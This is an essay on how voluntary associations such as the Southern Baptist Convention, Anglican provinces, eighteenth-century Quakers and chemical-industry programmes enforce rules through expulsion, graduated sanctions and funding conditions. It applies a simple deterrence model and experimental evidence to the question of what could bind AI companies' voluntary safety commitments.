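# How voluntary associations police their members, and what could bind frontier AI safety commitments

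## What a voluntary association is and when its threats deter

A voluntary association is a body whose members join by choice and may leave, and whose rules bind them only because they joined. Examples include churches, trade associations, professional societies and merchant groups. Nearly all have rules that some members break, but the people who run them usually cannot send police, seize property or dismiss a member's staff, so they rely on weaker means. The best known is expulsion, which ends a membership against the member's will. Philosophers first wrote about the problem of enforcing such rules with churches in mind, and economists later studied it in industries. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face it too, because much of what they have promised about safety consists of voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law required.

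A voluntary association sometimes has little power over its members. The Southern Baptist Convention can decide which churches belong to it, but it cannot dismiss their pastors. In June 2023, representatives at its annual meeting voted 9,700 to 806 to uphold the expulsion of Fern Creek Baptist Church in Louisville, Kentucky, because its pastor, Linda Barnes Popham, is a woman. She kept her job because the congregation, as the local television station WDRB reported, had voted to keep her after 30 years in the post. Two months after the convention's vote, *A church in Louisville is standing behind its female pastor, despite controversy* (Karthikeyan, 2023) described her playing the piano and delivering the sermon on a Sunday morning.

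### Two questions to ask of any association

The convention is a federation, meaning a voluntary association whose members are self-governing organisations, in this case churches. *Organizations and meta-organizations* (Ahrne and Brunsson, 2005) argues that such bodies differ enough from associations of individuals to need their own theory. *Exploring meta-organizations' diversity and agency* (Garaudel, 2020) lists some of the differences, including that federations depend far more on each member, decide more by consensus than by hierarchy, and compete with their own members for authority. Losing one member, for example, matters far more to a federation of six companies than to a club of ten thousand people.

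Enforcement here means anything an association does to make members keep its rules or to penalize them for breaking them, such as the Southern Baptist Convention's removal of Fern Creek. The convention lacked central authority, which is the power to compel a member that refuses, through state force, ownership of the member's property or the right to appoint its leaders. Article IV of the convention's constitution rules out any authority over another Baptist body, and its *Resolution on the Autonomy of Baptist Churches* describes each congregation as free from coercion by other churches and by general Baptist bodies.

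In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke drew the line in much the same place. He defined a church as a "voluntary society" that people join freely. Its proper means of correcting members are exhortation, admonition and advice. If those fail, it may expel the offender, which is the "last and utmost force" it has. The expelled person keeps their house, land and money, because only the civil magistrate may touch those. The argument also applies outside religion. Goldie points out in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that Locke put churches on the same footing as other associations, including companies of merchants.

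Real associations often sit some way from Locke's line. To place one, it helps to ask whether it can compel a member that refuses and what a member loses by leaving.

The Southern Baptist Convention does not compel churches to belong. A church that leaves loses its vote at the annual meeting, where the constitution allows each cooperating church between two and twelve voting representatives, depending partly on how much it gives. Only members of cooperating churches may serve as the convention's officers, trustees or missionaries. Expulsion can also put a church's other memberships at risk. After the June vote, Fern Creek faced a possible second expulsion, from the Kentucky Baptist Convention. But a departing church keeps its building, its pastor and the money it used to send to the convention.

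Other denominations have more control over their congregations. The United Methodist Church requires congregations to hold their buildings in trust for the denomination, so a congregation that leaves may lose its building, and a civil court may well enforce the trust. Its bishops also appoint the pastors. A dispute like Fern Creek's, in which the congregation wanted to keep its pastor and the denomination wanted her gone, would go quite differently there.

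State bars go further. In many US states, a lawyer must belong to the state bar to practise. The state's highest court, usually acting on the bar's findings, can withdraw a lawyer's licence, and practising without one is illegal. Lawyers are free to resign from the bar, but they then have to stop practising law, so their membership is voluntary only in a limited sense.

A trade association of AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, is near the opposite end. The Forum is a non-profit whose membership page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not own its members or choose their leaders. A company that left would lose some shared technical work and perhaps some of its reputation as a safety-minded firm, but it would keep its models, customers and chips.

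So "no central authority" is a matter of degree, and a body with no power to command can still have a strong hold on its members if leaving would hurt them enough. This matters for the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning. Its model, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees US brokers. Much of FINRA's hold on brokers comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the AI companies plan to proceed without government oversight. Unless some law or large customer makes membership necessary, a firm could quit the new body and carry on business as before.

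### Free riders and weak performers

Firms join bodies that restrict them partly because they share a reputation. Lenox (2003) explains in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* that outsiders can seldom tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they tend to judge the industry as a whole. After an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, shares in chemical companies that had no part in it also fell. A firm gains little from its own spending on safety if other firms can ruin its reputation, so they all have a reason to act together.

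A better reputation for an industry benefits every firm in it, including firms that paid nothing to improve it. A free rider is a member that enjoys the group's reputation or protection without bearing the cost of its rules, and a firm that never joins can do the same from outside. If every firm did this, the common effort would collapse. It sometimes survives because some firms have so much to lose from its failure that they pay regardless of what others do. In Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme that the US chemical industry's trade association began in 1989, these were large firms with most of their business in chemicals, such as Dow and DuPont.

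Membership protects a firm because it can cite the association's code in court as evidence of due care, and activists may turn their attention elsewhere. The firms with the worst records need that protection most. If nobody screens applicants or checks on members, the result is adverse selection, in which weak performers join in disproportionate numbers and membership becomes a less reliable sign of good conduct. Any member also has a reason to let its own efforts slip, since it keeps the protection either way, a problem economists call moral hazard.

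Lenox and Andrew King found both patterns in Responsible Care. During its first decade, firms monitored themselves and the association had no history of expelling anyone. A few large, cleaner companies joined, but dirtier ones were generally more likely to. Members cut their toxic emissions no faster than non-members, and there was weak evidence that they were slower. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later studied four trade-association programmes and more than 4,000 US firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had expelled members who did not comply, and the less successful ones had not. Lenox offers the link to expulsion as a conjecture, because there were only four programmes and they also differed in other ways. King reaches a similar view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, where he puts a direct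 means of punishing firms first among the conditions for an effective programme and impartial checking second.

### The deterrence condition

How large does the punishment have to be? Take a member that is tempted to break a rule, and suppose that the association's only penalty is expulsion. Membership is worth *b* a year to this member. Benefits in the future count for less than benefits today, and the discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures by how much: with *d* = 0.9, a dollar next year is worth 90 cents now. A membership that continues indefinitely is then worth

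*b* + *bd* + *bd*² + … = *b*/(1 − *d*).

Expulsion does not take all of this away. The expelled member may find a rival body to join, or may go on enjoying the industry's good name for nothing. Call the share of the benefit that is still available outside *s*; what the member stands to lose is (1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *d*). Nor is the loss certain, because the association may never discover the breach, or may discover it and do nothing. Let *p* be the chance that it both catches and punishes the member, and let *g* be the one-off gain from breaking the rule. A member that cares only about these sums complies when

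*p* × (1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *d*) > *g*.

Suppose membership is worth $2 million a year, the discount factor *d* is 0.9, the chance of punishment is 0.3 and breaking the rule would bring in $4 million. Future membership is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9), or $20 million. If the member could get none of that value outside the association, its expected loss from breaking the rule is 0.3 × 20, or $6 million, and it complies. With the same rule and inspectors, if it could get 80 per cent of the value outside, the expected loss falls to 0.3 × 0.2 × 20, or $1.2 million, and it breaks the rule.

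| Share of benefit available outside (*s*) | Loss if expelled | Expected loss at *p* = 0.3 | Response to a $4 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $6 million | Complies |
| 1/3 | $13.3 million | $4 million | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | $10 million | $3 million | Breaks the rule |
| 0.8 | $4 million | $1.2 million | Breaks the rule |

Better detection would not make the threat deter in the last case. Even if the association caught and expelled every offender, the loss would be $4 million, which only equals the gain. If members had nothing available outside, any chance of punishment above one in five would be enough to deter them.

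The loss from leaving also limits every other penalty. A member facing a fine larger than (1 − *s*) × *b*/(1 − *d*) does better to resign than to pay, and Lenox notes that firms in industry programmes can escape punishment this way. An association can enforce a larger penalty only where a contract, a property deed or a statute still binds the member after it leaves.

A breach that saves money every year is harder to deter than one that saves money only once. Suppose that skipping a safety test saves a company *h* a year, that punishment comes at once or not at all, and that the company keeps skipping the test after it is expelled, since the rule no longer binds it. The total saving is then worth *h*/(1 − *d*), the discount factor cancels, and the condition for deterrence becomes *p* × (1 − *s*) × *b* > *h*. With the figures above, and if none of the membership's benefits are available outside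 the association, the threat of losing a membership worth $2 million a year fails to deter any breach that saves more than $600,000 a year.

The formula captures free riding through *s* and adverse selection through *p*. Where outsiders enjoy the group's reputation as fully as members do, *s* is close to 1 and an expelled member loses almost nothing. Where nobody checks, *p* is close to 0 and a weak performer can collect *b* while ignoring the rules, which is roughly what happened in the early years of Responsible Care.

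Each tool of private enforcement mainly changes one of the terms. Inspection raises *p*. Grants raise *b*, as does a credential that customers look for as a sign that its holder meets a standard. Gatekeepers, meaning outside parties such as insurers or buyers whose cooperation a member needs, lower *s* when they turn away firms that the association has expelled. A contract under which the offender forfeits a deposit reduces *g*.

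### What the formula leaves out

The term *p* depends partly on whether the association chooses to expel a member. Expulsion loses it dues, influence and sometimes credibility, and the loss is greatest when the member is large. Lenox thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed if its leading firms had left. A threat to expel one of them would have been hard to believe, so *p* was probably lowest for the members whose conduct mattered most. This problem is especially severe in federations with only a few members.

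This calculation also leaves out loyalty and shame. Popham told Karthikeyan that she had been loyal to the Southern Baptists "to probably a fault", and Chris Towles, a deacon at Fern Creek, said that the expulsion felt like being thrown out of the family. Such feelings make expulsion more painful and can keep a member in line when the calculation alone would not. How much they affect businesses is doubtful. Some sociologists hold that shaming and shared norms can replace formal penalties, but Lenox found that informal pressure had not prevented adverse selection in the chemical industry of the early 1990s.

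Belief in the rule itself can matter more than either. A member that agrees with a rule gains little by breaking it, so *g* is small and even a weak threat is enough to deter it. If the member thinks the rule is wrong, *g* can be larger than anything the association can withhold. Fern Creek could have stayed in the convention by giving up its pastor, but its members had backed the pastor unanimously. Popham told WDRB after the vote that "it kind of feels free," and Towles said that losing the membership mattered less to them than they had expected.

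## Expulsion and the lesser sanctions that come before it

Several milder measures resemble expulsion. An association can suspend a member, taking away some or all of its rights until a set term ends or the member meets a condition. A federation can refuse to seat a member's delegates at one meeting, so the member loses its vote there but keeps its membership. A church can break communion with another church, which means it stops sharing sacraments and clergy with it. This needs no decision by the federation, and both churches may keep their places in the wider body.

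### How the Southern Baptist Convention removes a church

The Southern Baptist Convention has no fines or suspensions. A church either is or is not in "friendly cooperation" with it, and Article III of the convention's constitution sets five tests for that status. The church's faith and practice must closely match the Baptist Faith and Message, the convention's statement of faith. The church must have formally approved its intention to cooperate, for example by filing the annual report the convention asks for, and must have given something to the convention's common work in the previous fiscal year. It must not act against the convention's beliefs on sexual abuse, and it must not endorse ethnic discrimination.

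Before 1992, the convention's only test was money, according to Baptist News Global. After one church ordained an openly gay person and another blessed a same-sex union, the convention barred churches that endorse homosexual behaviour. In 2014 its voting delegates, called messengers, began merging that ban into the broader test about the statement of faith. The abuse standard passed the second of its two required votes in 2021 (Burgess, 2021, *Southern Baptist Convention takes stronger stand on sexual abuse*).

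Since 2019 a standing Credentials Committee has looked into whether particular churches meet the tests. Two of its nine members serve because of other offices they hold, and the convention elects the other seven for three-year terms. Between annual meetings, a report from an individual can prompt an inquiry, and the committee provides an online form for this. The bylaws do not limit who may raise a concern, but the committee refuses anonymous reports because it wants someone it can contact. It can question a church but cannot make the church answer. Its first chair, Stacy Bramlett, told Baptist Press, the convention's news service, that it had "no investigative authority or power", in an interview carried by Biblical Recorder (2019).

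If the committee concludes that a church fails a test, it sends its opinion and reasons to the Executive Committee, which acts for the convention between annual meetings. The Executive Committee must decide at its next meeting, and its decision is final unless the church appeals. Under Bylaw 8 of the Southern Baptist Convention, the church must submit any appeal in writing at least 30 days before the annual meeting. One person then speaks for the church and one for the committees, normally for no more than three minutes each, and the messengers decide by majority vote. If the church wins, its own messengers are seated immediately. If it loses, it can still apply for reconsideration after addressing whatever led to its removal.

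A question can also come up during the annual meeting. The Credentials Committee may then take time to study it or recommend an immediate vote. The church's messengers keep their seats unless the convention rules against them.

Because the committee cannot investigate, it often removes a church for failing to respond. In February 2026 the Executive Committee cut ties with The Crossing Church in Tampa, Florida, and Zion Temple Baptist Church in O'Fallon, Illinois. Both churches' websites listed women pastors, but the stated reason was a "lack of intent to cooperate" in resolving a question of faith and practice (Erlanson 2026, *WRAP-UP*). The committee had used nearly the same words about Freedom Church in Vero Beach, Florida, in a case about an abuse allegation.

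Some Southern Baptists think the procedure gives committees too much power. In 2024 a study group proposed that messengers alone decide which churches may send messengers, as they had before 2019. Glenn LaRue, an Ohio pastor, objected that messengers already had the final say through appeals (Thornton, 2024, *Messengers approve four recommendations on how to deal with churches' 'friendly cooperation'*). The proposal passed as written. In 2025 Derek Allen, an Alabama pastor, moved for a full review of the criteria and the appeals process (Rash, 2025, *Two Alabama Baptists submit motions during opening session of SBC Annual Meeting*). The Executive Committee declined in February 2026 to appoint a committee for the review, and pointed to the existing bylaw.

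### What the committee has done with more than 800 cases

Jonathan Sams, the committee's chair, reported on its work to the annual meeting in Orlando in June 2026. According to Biblical Recorder (2026), the committee had considered more than 800 churches in seven years. About 600 of the cases, or 75 per cent, involved allegations of sexual abuse and the church's response to them.

In the last of those years, it handled inquiries about nearly 200 churches, 114 of them new, and completed more than 100 inquiries. Three ended with a recommendation to the Executive Committee, and ten with the church withdrawing voluntarily. Sams said the "vast majority" of inquiries found the church to be in friendly cooperation. More than 100 of the churches with messengers in the hall had been through an inquiry.

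In seven years the committee received 58 reports of churches where a woman served as a pastor or used the title, and 44 of these churches were Southern Baptist. Twenty withdrew after the committee contacted them, and the committee recommended removing ten others. The remaining 14 may include churches that changed a job or title, churches that the committee cleared, and cases still open. Twice as many churches withdrew as were recommended for removal, so a count of expulsions alone would miss most of the departures.

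Abuse cases seldom led to removal. The first church removed under the new system was Ranchland Heights Baptist Church in Midland, Texas, which knowingly employed a registered sex offender as its pastor. The Executive Committee voted unanimously to remove it in February 2020, according to Christianity Today (2020). Three years later the magazine counted only a handful of removals over abuse, and most of those churches, like Ranchland Heights, had knowingly employed a registered offender.

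One explanation is that most churches respond properly once someone asks. Sams pointed to congregations seeking training in abuse prevention. Another is that a committee of volunteers with no power to investigate can act only where the facts are already public, as they are with a registered offender. When the online form appeared, Christa Brown, who survived abuse by a Southern Baptist pastor, argued that the convention had failed survivors yet again (Brown, 2019, *SBC's new reporting process again fails clergy sex abuse survivors*). The committee keeps its deliberations confidential unless it recommends removal, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the cleared churches had changed anything.

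### Saddleback and the limits of the penalty

Saddleback Church in Lake Forest, California, is one of the best-known congregations the Southern Baptist Convention has expelled. It was a megachurch founded by Rick Warren, who had been an evangelical celebrity for decades. The dispute began with a social media post about ordaining women on the church's staff. In February 2023 the convention's Executive Committee removed Saddleback because it had "a female teaching pastor functioning in the office of a pastor," as quoted in The Baptist Record's *Messengers uphold expulsion of churches 'not in friendly cooperation'* (2023).

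Saddleback, Fern Creek and Freedom all appealed to the annual meeting that June. Warren used his three minutes to ask the messengers to tolerate the disagreement for the sake of common mission work, but he did not offer to change Saddleback's staff. The messengers upheld Saddleback's removal by 9,437 votes to 1,212, or 88 per cent. They upheld the removal of Freedom Church, the abuse case, by a wider margin of 9,984 to 343 (Baptist Courier, *2023 SBC*, 2023).

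Like any removed church, Saddleback lost its votes at the annual meeting and its members' eligibility for convention posts. The votes mattered little to a church of its size, since it could send at most twelve messengers and messengers cast over 10,600 ballots on its appeal.

A removed church can often keep other Baptist ties too. Baptist Women in Ministry's *IF YOUR CHURCH WISHES TO BE REMOVED FROM SBC LISTINGS* (2026), a guide for churches that want to leave, advises that in most cases they can stay in their local association, their state convention or both. For many churches, then, *s*, the last section's term for the share of a membership's benefits still available outside, is large. It was smaller for Freedom Church because the Florida Baptist Convention and the local association had removed it the year before.

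### The 2026 amendment on women pastors

The rule that removed Saddleback was in the convention's statement of faith, not its constitution. The convention had limited the office of pastor to men in that statement in 2000, but its leaders said then that they did not intend to impose this on congregations. Albert Mohler, president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary, said at the time that Southern Baptists would not dictate another congregation's choice of pastor. For about two decades the convention took no national action against churches with women pastors. *How women pastors became public enemy No. 1 in the SBC* (Smietana, 2026) traces the change to the 2019 committee. The convention had made it easier to remove churches over racism and abuse, and opponents of women pastors soon began to use the easier process for their own cause.

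Mohler changed his mind, and in June 2026 proposed a sixth test. Under it, a cooperating church could not "affirm, appoint, or endorse" a woman in the office or function of a pastor, specifically preaching to the assembled congregation. *Messengers gather to conduct the business of the convention at annual meeting* (Southern Baptist Texan, 2026) gives the full wording. The registration secretary, Don Currence, reported 8,074 ballots cast, with 6,028 in favour, 2,026 against and 20 disallowed. The share in favour was 74.66 per cent, as reported in *Mohler amendment to SBC Constitution passes* (Baptist Standard, 2026). *Truth and Unity Amendment Receives Initial Two-thirds Approval* (Barkley, 2026) gives 76.66 per cent, which does not match the count in the same article.

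The amendment is not yet in force. The constitution requires two-thirds of the votes at two consecutive annual meetings, and the second vote is due in Indianapolis in June 2027. An earlier version failed in 2024 with 61 per cent of the vote, according to Christianity Today.

Supporters of the amendment wanted clarity, because the committee must now argue that a church with a woman pastor does not "closely identify" with the statement of faith, and Southern Baptists disagree about whether that covers associate pastors (Associated Press, 2026). Doug Mize, a South Carolina pastor, opposed the amendment because the convention was already voting such churches out and he thought the new text reached too far. An explicit rule makes removal more predictable, which should strengthen the threat, but the clause about preaching also covers churches where no woman has the title of pastor.

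Few churches ever broke the older rule. In 2000, when the convention expelled no church for breaking it, fewer than 0.1% of its 41,000 churches had a woman as senior pastor. In 2023 Mike Law, a Virginia pastor who wanted a ban, claimed to have found 170 churches, out of more than 40,000, where women held any pastoral title. Most congregations followed the rule because they agreed with it or had never been tempted to break it, so the threat of expulsion explains little of their compliance.

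### The Anglican Communion, which cannot expel

The Anglican Communion is a group of 42 self-governing churches, called provinces, that grew out of the Church of England. Its symbolic head is the Archbishop of Canterbury, and it has three international gatherings: the Lambeth Conference of bishops, the Anglican Consultative Council and the Primates' Meeting of the provinces' senior bishops. None of them has a recognised power to expel a province.

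In 2003 the Episcopal Church, the Anglican Communion's main province in the United States, consecrated an openly gay bishop. Some provinces, including Uganda's, broke communion with it, but it remained in the Anglican Communion. In 2015 it changed its rules to allow same-sex marriage, and in January 2016 the primates responded with what they called "consequences". For three years Episcopalians were not to represent the Communion on ecumenical bodies, sit on its internal standing committee or take part in its decisions on doctrine and polity. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury, said these were not sanctions, since the primates had no power to impose any.

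The consequences were in effect a partial suspension, and other Anglican bodies did not treat it as binding. The Episcopal delegates attended and voted at the Anglican Consultative Council's meeting in Lusaka in April 2016. One of them, Bishop Ian Douglas, did not stand for the council's chair. The Episcopal Church kept its marriage rules, and in 2018 it widened access to same-sex weddings in dioceses whose bishops had refused them. The loss of a few committee seats had no visible effect on a policy to which the church was firmly committed.

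Conservative provinces then used the only strong measure open to them, which was to leave. Gafcon, a movement of conservative Anglicans founded in 2008, announced in October 2025 that it rejected the Communion's central institutions and was forming its own "Global Anglican Communion". Two weeks earlier the Church of England had named Sarah Mullally the first female Archbishop of Canterbury. Gafcon asked its provinces to stop attending meetings the archbishop calls and to stop giving money to the Consultative Council or accepting it.

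By August 2026 the new body had a governing council and planned a headquarters in Abuja, Nigeria, according to Crossmap News' *Gafcon-led Global Anglican Communion to establish headquarters in Abuja, Nigeria* (2026). Its members had not cut every tie with the Anglican Communion, and in September The Tablet's *Gafcon keeps contact with Anglican Communion despite forming breakaway council* (2026) described continuing talks. When a federation cannot expel members, those who want the rule enforced may leave instead, and they can take much of the fellowship with them. Andy Lines, a delegate to Gafcon's 2026 conference, wrote in Evangelicals Now's *Anglicans* (2026) of belonging there to a "diverse but united communion".

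### Quaker discipline over slaveholding

Eighteenth-century Quakers took several steps before expelling a member. Local monthly meetings kept the membership rolls and handled discipline, and a yearly meeting set policy for a whole region. A member who broke a rule could expect a private visit first, then a visit from a small committee, and then a hearing before the monthly meeting. A member who still refused to admit the fault faced disownment, the Quaker term for expulsion. Disowned people could still attend worship, but they could no longer take part in the meeting's business or marry under its care. They could rejoin if they acknowledged the fault in writing.

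The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, which covered Pennsylvania and New Jersey, took decades to apply these escalating sanctions to slavery. Quakers in Germantown protested against slaveholding in 1688, but the yearly meeting set the protest aside. In 1754 it published a letter urging members not to buy slaves. In 1758 it told monthly meetings to refuse contributions from members who bought or sold slaves and to exclude them from meetings for business. It also appointed a committee, including the preacher John Woolman, to visit slaveholders at home and persuade them to free the people they held. In 1774 it made buying and selling slaves grounds for disownment, and in 1776 it extended the penalty to members who refused to free their slaves.

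In *Quakers and Slavery* (1985), Jean Soderlund estimates that about 70 per cent of the yearly meeting's leaders owned slaves in its first decades, against about 10 per cent by the mid-1750s. By 1758, slaveholders no longer dominated the body that would have to discipline them, so few of its leaders stood to lose from a stricter rule.

The eighteen years between exclusion from business and disownment also gave owners time. Some freed their slaves after repeated visits, and monthly meetings kept records of the manumission papers. Others died or left. By the early 1780s few members in the region still held slaves. The threat of disownment was believable because meetings in these years readily disowned people for other faults. Jack Marietta's *The Reformation of American Quakerism* (1984) found that the most common of these were marriage offences, such as marrying a non-Quaker.

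Some members refused to comply, including Stephen Hopkins, a former governor of Rhode Island who later signed the Declaration of Independence. His meeting disowned him in 1773, under New England's similar rules, because he would not free an enslaved woman in his household.

### Why start with small penalties

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom listed eight features shared by villages and irrigation groups that had managed common resources for generations. One was graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and rise with repeated or more serious breaches. In some Japanese villages that shared mountain land, a patrol might settle a minor breach by demanding saké from the offender. Serious or repeated breaches could lead to a larger fine, loss of access to the land and eventually banishment from the village.

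Her explanation is that most people in such groups will keep a rule if they believe others are keeping it too. A small fine reminds an offender that someone is watching and reassures everyone else. A large fine imposed on someone who broke the rule once in an emergency may leave that person resentful and less willing to comply later.

Small penalties can also deter better because an association is more willing to use them. A suspension of *k* years costs the member

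*b*(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*),

where *b* is the yearly value of membership and *d* the discount factor. Take the last section's figures, with membership worth $2 million a year, a discount factor of 0.9 and nothing available outside. Expulsion costs the member $20 million. A three-year suspension costs $2 million, then $1.8 million, then $1.62 million, or $5.42 million in all. Now suppose that the association flinches from expelling a valued member and would do it only one time in ten, but would suspend one time in two. The expected loss is $2 million under the threat of expulsion and $2.71 million under the threat of suspension. This holds only if the member would rather sit out the suspension than resign, so suspension depends on the same loss from leaving that gives expulsion its force.

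Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás, in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010), examined 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's principles and found the principles well supported. They split three of the eight into finer parts and left graduated sanctions unchanged. But the studies were observational, and mild penalties may be partly a result of cooperation, because a community that already trusts its members may find it easy to keep penalties mild. Most of the cases were also small groups of farmers, fishers or herders who depended on one local resource and could not easily leave, whereas churches and companies usually can.

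### Experiments on expulsion and punishment

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of cause and effect because the researcher decides which groups may punish. Most use a public-goods game. Each player receives tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among the players, whether or not they contributed. The group earns the most when everyone gives everything, but each player earns more by giving nothing while the others give. Without punishment, contributions typically start at around half of the tokens and fall from round to round.

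Matthias Cinyabuguma, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman added a vote on expulsion in *Cooperation under the Threat of Expulsion in a Public Goods Experiment* (2005). Each session had sixteen players and fifteen rounds. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could vote to expel them. Expelled players spent the remaining rounds in a separate group with fewer tokens. Contributions rose to nearly 100 per cent of the tokens, well above those in sessions without a vote, and total earnings were higher too. Contributions fell at the end, as the formula predicts, because membership is worth nothing when no rounds remain.

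In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach had 84 participants play 30 rounds of a game in which each player could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot that the experimenter multiplied by 1.6. Before each round, players chose between a group with no penalties and a group whose members could spend a token to take three from another member or to give another member one.

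In a group of ten, each player receives 32 tokens if everyone contributes all 20. A player who contributes nothing while the other nine contribute everything keeps 20 tokens and receives 28.8 from the pot, for a total of 48.8, so free riding gains 16.8 tokens. If six of the others each spend one token on punishment, the free rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than free riding gained.

Only about a third of the players chose the punishing group at first. By the end more than 90 per cent had joined it, and they contributed nearly everything. Contributions in the penalty-free group had fallen almost to zero. Players could see what each group earned, so free riders had a selfish reason to move. Most raised their contributions as soon as they moved, and many began punishing others, although it cost them tokens.

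These results come from conditions that real associations rarely have. The players saw every contribution exactly, so no offence went undetected. The stakes were small, the participants were mostly students, and no one could turn to a lawyer or a rival association. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game in sixteen cities. They reported in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) that in some, including Athens and Muscat, players often punished people who had contributed generously, and penalties did little to raise cooperation.

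### Does expulsion reform members or only sort them?

An association that expels its offenders will look better even if nobody's conduct changes. If 10 of its 100 members break a rule and it expels all 10, compliance among members rises from 90 to 100 per cent, but still only 90 organisations keep the rule. To find out whether expulsion reformed anyone, researchers have to track the offenders, including those who left.

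The Southern Baptist cases look mostly like sorting, with churches leaving rather than changing their practice. Of the 44 churches reported for having women pastors, at least 30 withdrew or faced a recommendation for removal, so no more than 14 can have changed their practice to stay. Fern Creek and Saddleback both kept their pastors through a full appeal. But these are the churches most attached to the practice. The committee's figures leave out any congregation that decided against appointing a woman because it feared an inquiry, and there could be many of these or almost none.

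Experiments suggest instead that penalties can change how members behave. In the study by Gürerk and his co-authors, the same people contributed more once they had moved to the punishing group, so sorting cannot explain the rise. But the players had no convictions about the pot. They wanted money, and the penalties made cooperation profitable. Expulsion should therefore reform members who break a rule for money and remove those who break it on principle. Both happened among the Quakers, where some owners gave up their slaves after years of visits, while Hopkins chose to lose his membership.

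Whether sorting is enough depends on whom the rule protects. If the rule exists to keep a shared identity, as with the Baptist rule on pastors, removing the dissenters is enough. Sorting can also correct the adverse selection that Lenox found in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, because an association that removes its worst members gives outsiders a reason to trust the rest. It does much less to protect people outside the association. A chemical plant pollutes as much after its owner loses membership as before, and the woman Hopkins had refused to free was still a slave after his meeting disowned him.

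## Money and property as means of discipline

Expulsion ends an association's influence over a member, but money can give it influence over a member that stays, depending on who pays whom. A funding condition is a rule that one party will give, accept or keep providing money only if the other meets a stated norm. Governments use such rules too. US colleges that lose their accreditation lose access to federal student aid, and a government could refuse to buy AI systems from companies that fall short of a safety standard.

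Who pays whom in an association largely decides who can discipline whom. Members have a reason to obey a centre that pays them, because it can stop, but a centre that relies on its members' payments has a reason to please them. It can still refuse a member's money, as Philadelphia's Quakers did in 1758 with members who bought or sold slaves. But the centre then loses income, and refusal hurts the member only if giving brings standing or a say in how the money is spent.

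### The Southern Baptist Cooperative Program

Southern Baptist churches pay for most of what their national bodies do, largely through a common fund called the Cooperative Program. Each church decides how much to give and usually sends the money to its state convention, which keeps a share for its own work and forwards the rest to the Executive Committee in Nashville. The committee divides it among the national bodies by percentages that messengers approve at the annual meeting.

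The national budget for 2026–27 is $186 million. The International Mission Board, which sends missionaries abroad, is to receive 51 per cent, or $94.86 million (Chandler 2026, *Messengers Approve 51 Percent of CP Dollars for IMB*). The North American Mission Board, which starts churches in the United States and Canada, gets 22.64 per cent, or $42.1 million. *Proposed CP allocation budget moves IMB to 51 percent* (Barkley 2026) lists the other shares: 21.83 per cent for the seminaries and archives, 2.65 per cent for the Executive Committee and 1.64 per cent for the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, the convention's public-policy arm. Receipts in 2024–25 were $186.1 million, down 2.94 per cent.

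Giving is one of the Southern Baptist Convention's tests for membership, but its constitution sets no minimum. Larger gifts earn a church more messengers, or voting delegates. Each church may send two, plus another for each full per cent of its undesignated income that it gives to convention causes, or for each $6,000, up to a limit of twelve. A church can therefore reach the limit by giving $60,000, and giving $1 million earns it no more votes. In *2026 SBC Annual Meeting Report*, Adam (2026), a pastor, told his congregation that its giving was why it mattered to send messengers every year.

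Messengers can use the budget to reward or restrain the national bodies, but they do it slowly. They first approved the 51 per cent target for foreign missions in 2010 and reached it 16 years later. The Executive Committee took the largest cut to pay for it, about $660,000. Its president, Jeff Iorg, told messengers that he also attributed the cut to their decisions over five years to narrow the committee's work. Biblical Recorder reported that the previous year's budget had given the committee a one-time $3 million for legal costs from investigations into its handling of sexual abuse claims. The new budget has no such item.

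A single church can act faster. In February 2017 Prestonwood Baptist Church, a megachurch in Plano, Texas, put about $1 million of its Cooperative Program gifts in escrow. Its pastor, Jack Graham, objected to Russell Moore, then head of the Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission, who had sharply criticised Donald Trump and his evangelical supporters during the 2016 election. The Executive Committee opened a study of why churches were holding back money. Moore apologised in March for criticising some people too broadly, and Prestonwood resumed its gifts that spring. Moore stayed in his post until 2021.

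A million dollars is about half of one per cent of a budget the size of today's, so the convention could have managed without it. The danger was that other large churches would do the same. Prestonwood got an apology and perhaps a more careful commission, but not a new head for it. It is hard to say how much of the apology was due to the money.

Churches can also give outside the common fund. According to Erlanson, the Executive Committee's accounting office handled about $3.4 billion from the common fund in the 18 years to 2026. Gifts sent directly or earmarked for a particular cause came to almost $3.6 billion. A church that dislikes one national body can therefore support the others and remain a member in good standing.

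### Money that comes back with terms

Some of the money returns to the states with conditions attached. The North American Mission Board helps pay for missionaries and new churches under written agreements with state conventions. These agreements settle matters such as who hires and supervises the staff. State conventions outside the South have fewer churches and rely more on this money. They forward part of their churches' gifts to Nashville and must accept a national board's terms to get some of it back.

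Will McRaney, who led the Baptist Convention of Maryland/Delaware until 2015, alleged in a lawsuit that the board threatened to withdraw its funding for the convention when he resisted its terms, and that it helped bring about his dismissal. The board denied wrongdoing. A federal appeals court held in 2025 that judges could not decide the case without intruding on internal church matters, so no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

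The board also sets terms for new congregations. A pastor who wants its support to start a church must affirm the convention's statement of faith, and the new church is expected to give to the Cooperative Program. These terms bind a church most in its early years, when it has few members and no building. The support is temporary, and once the church can cover its own expenses, the board has little left to withhold.

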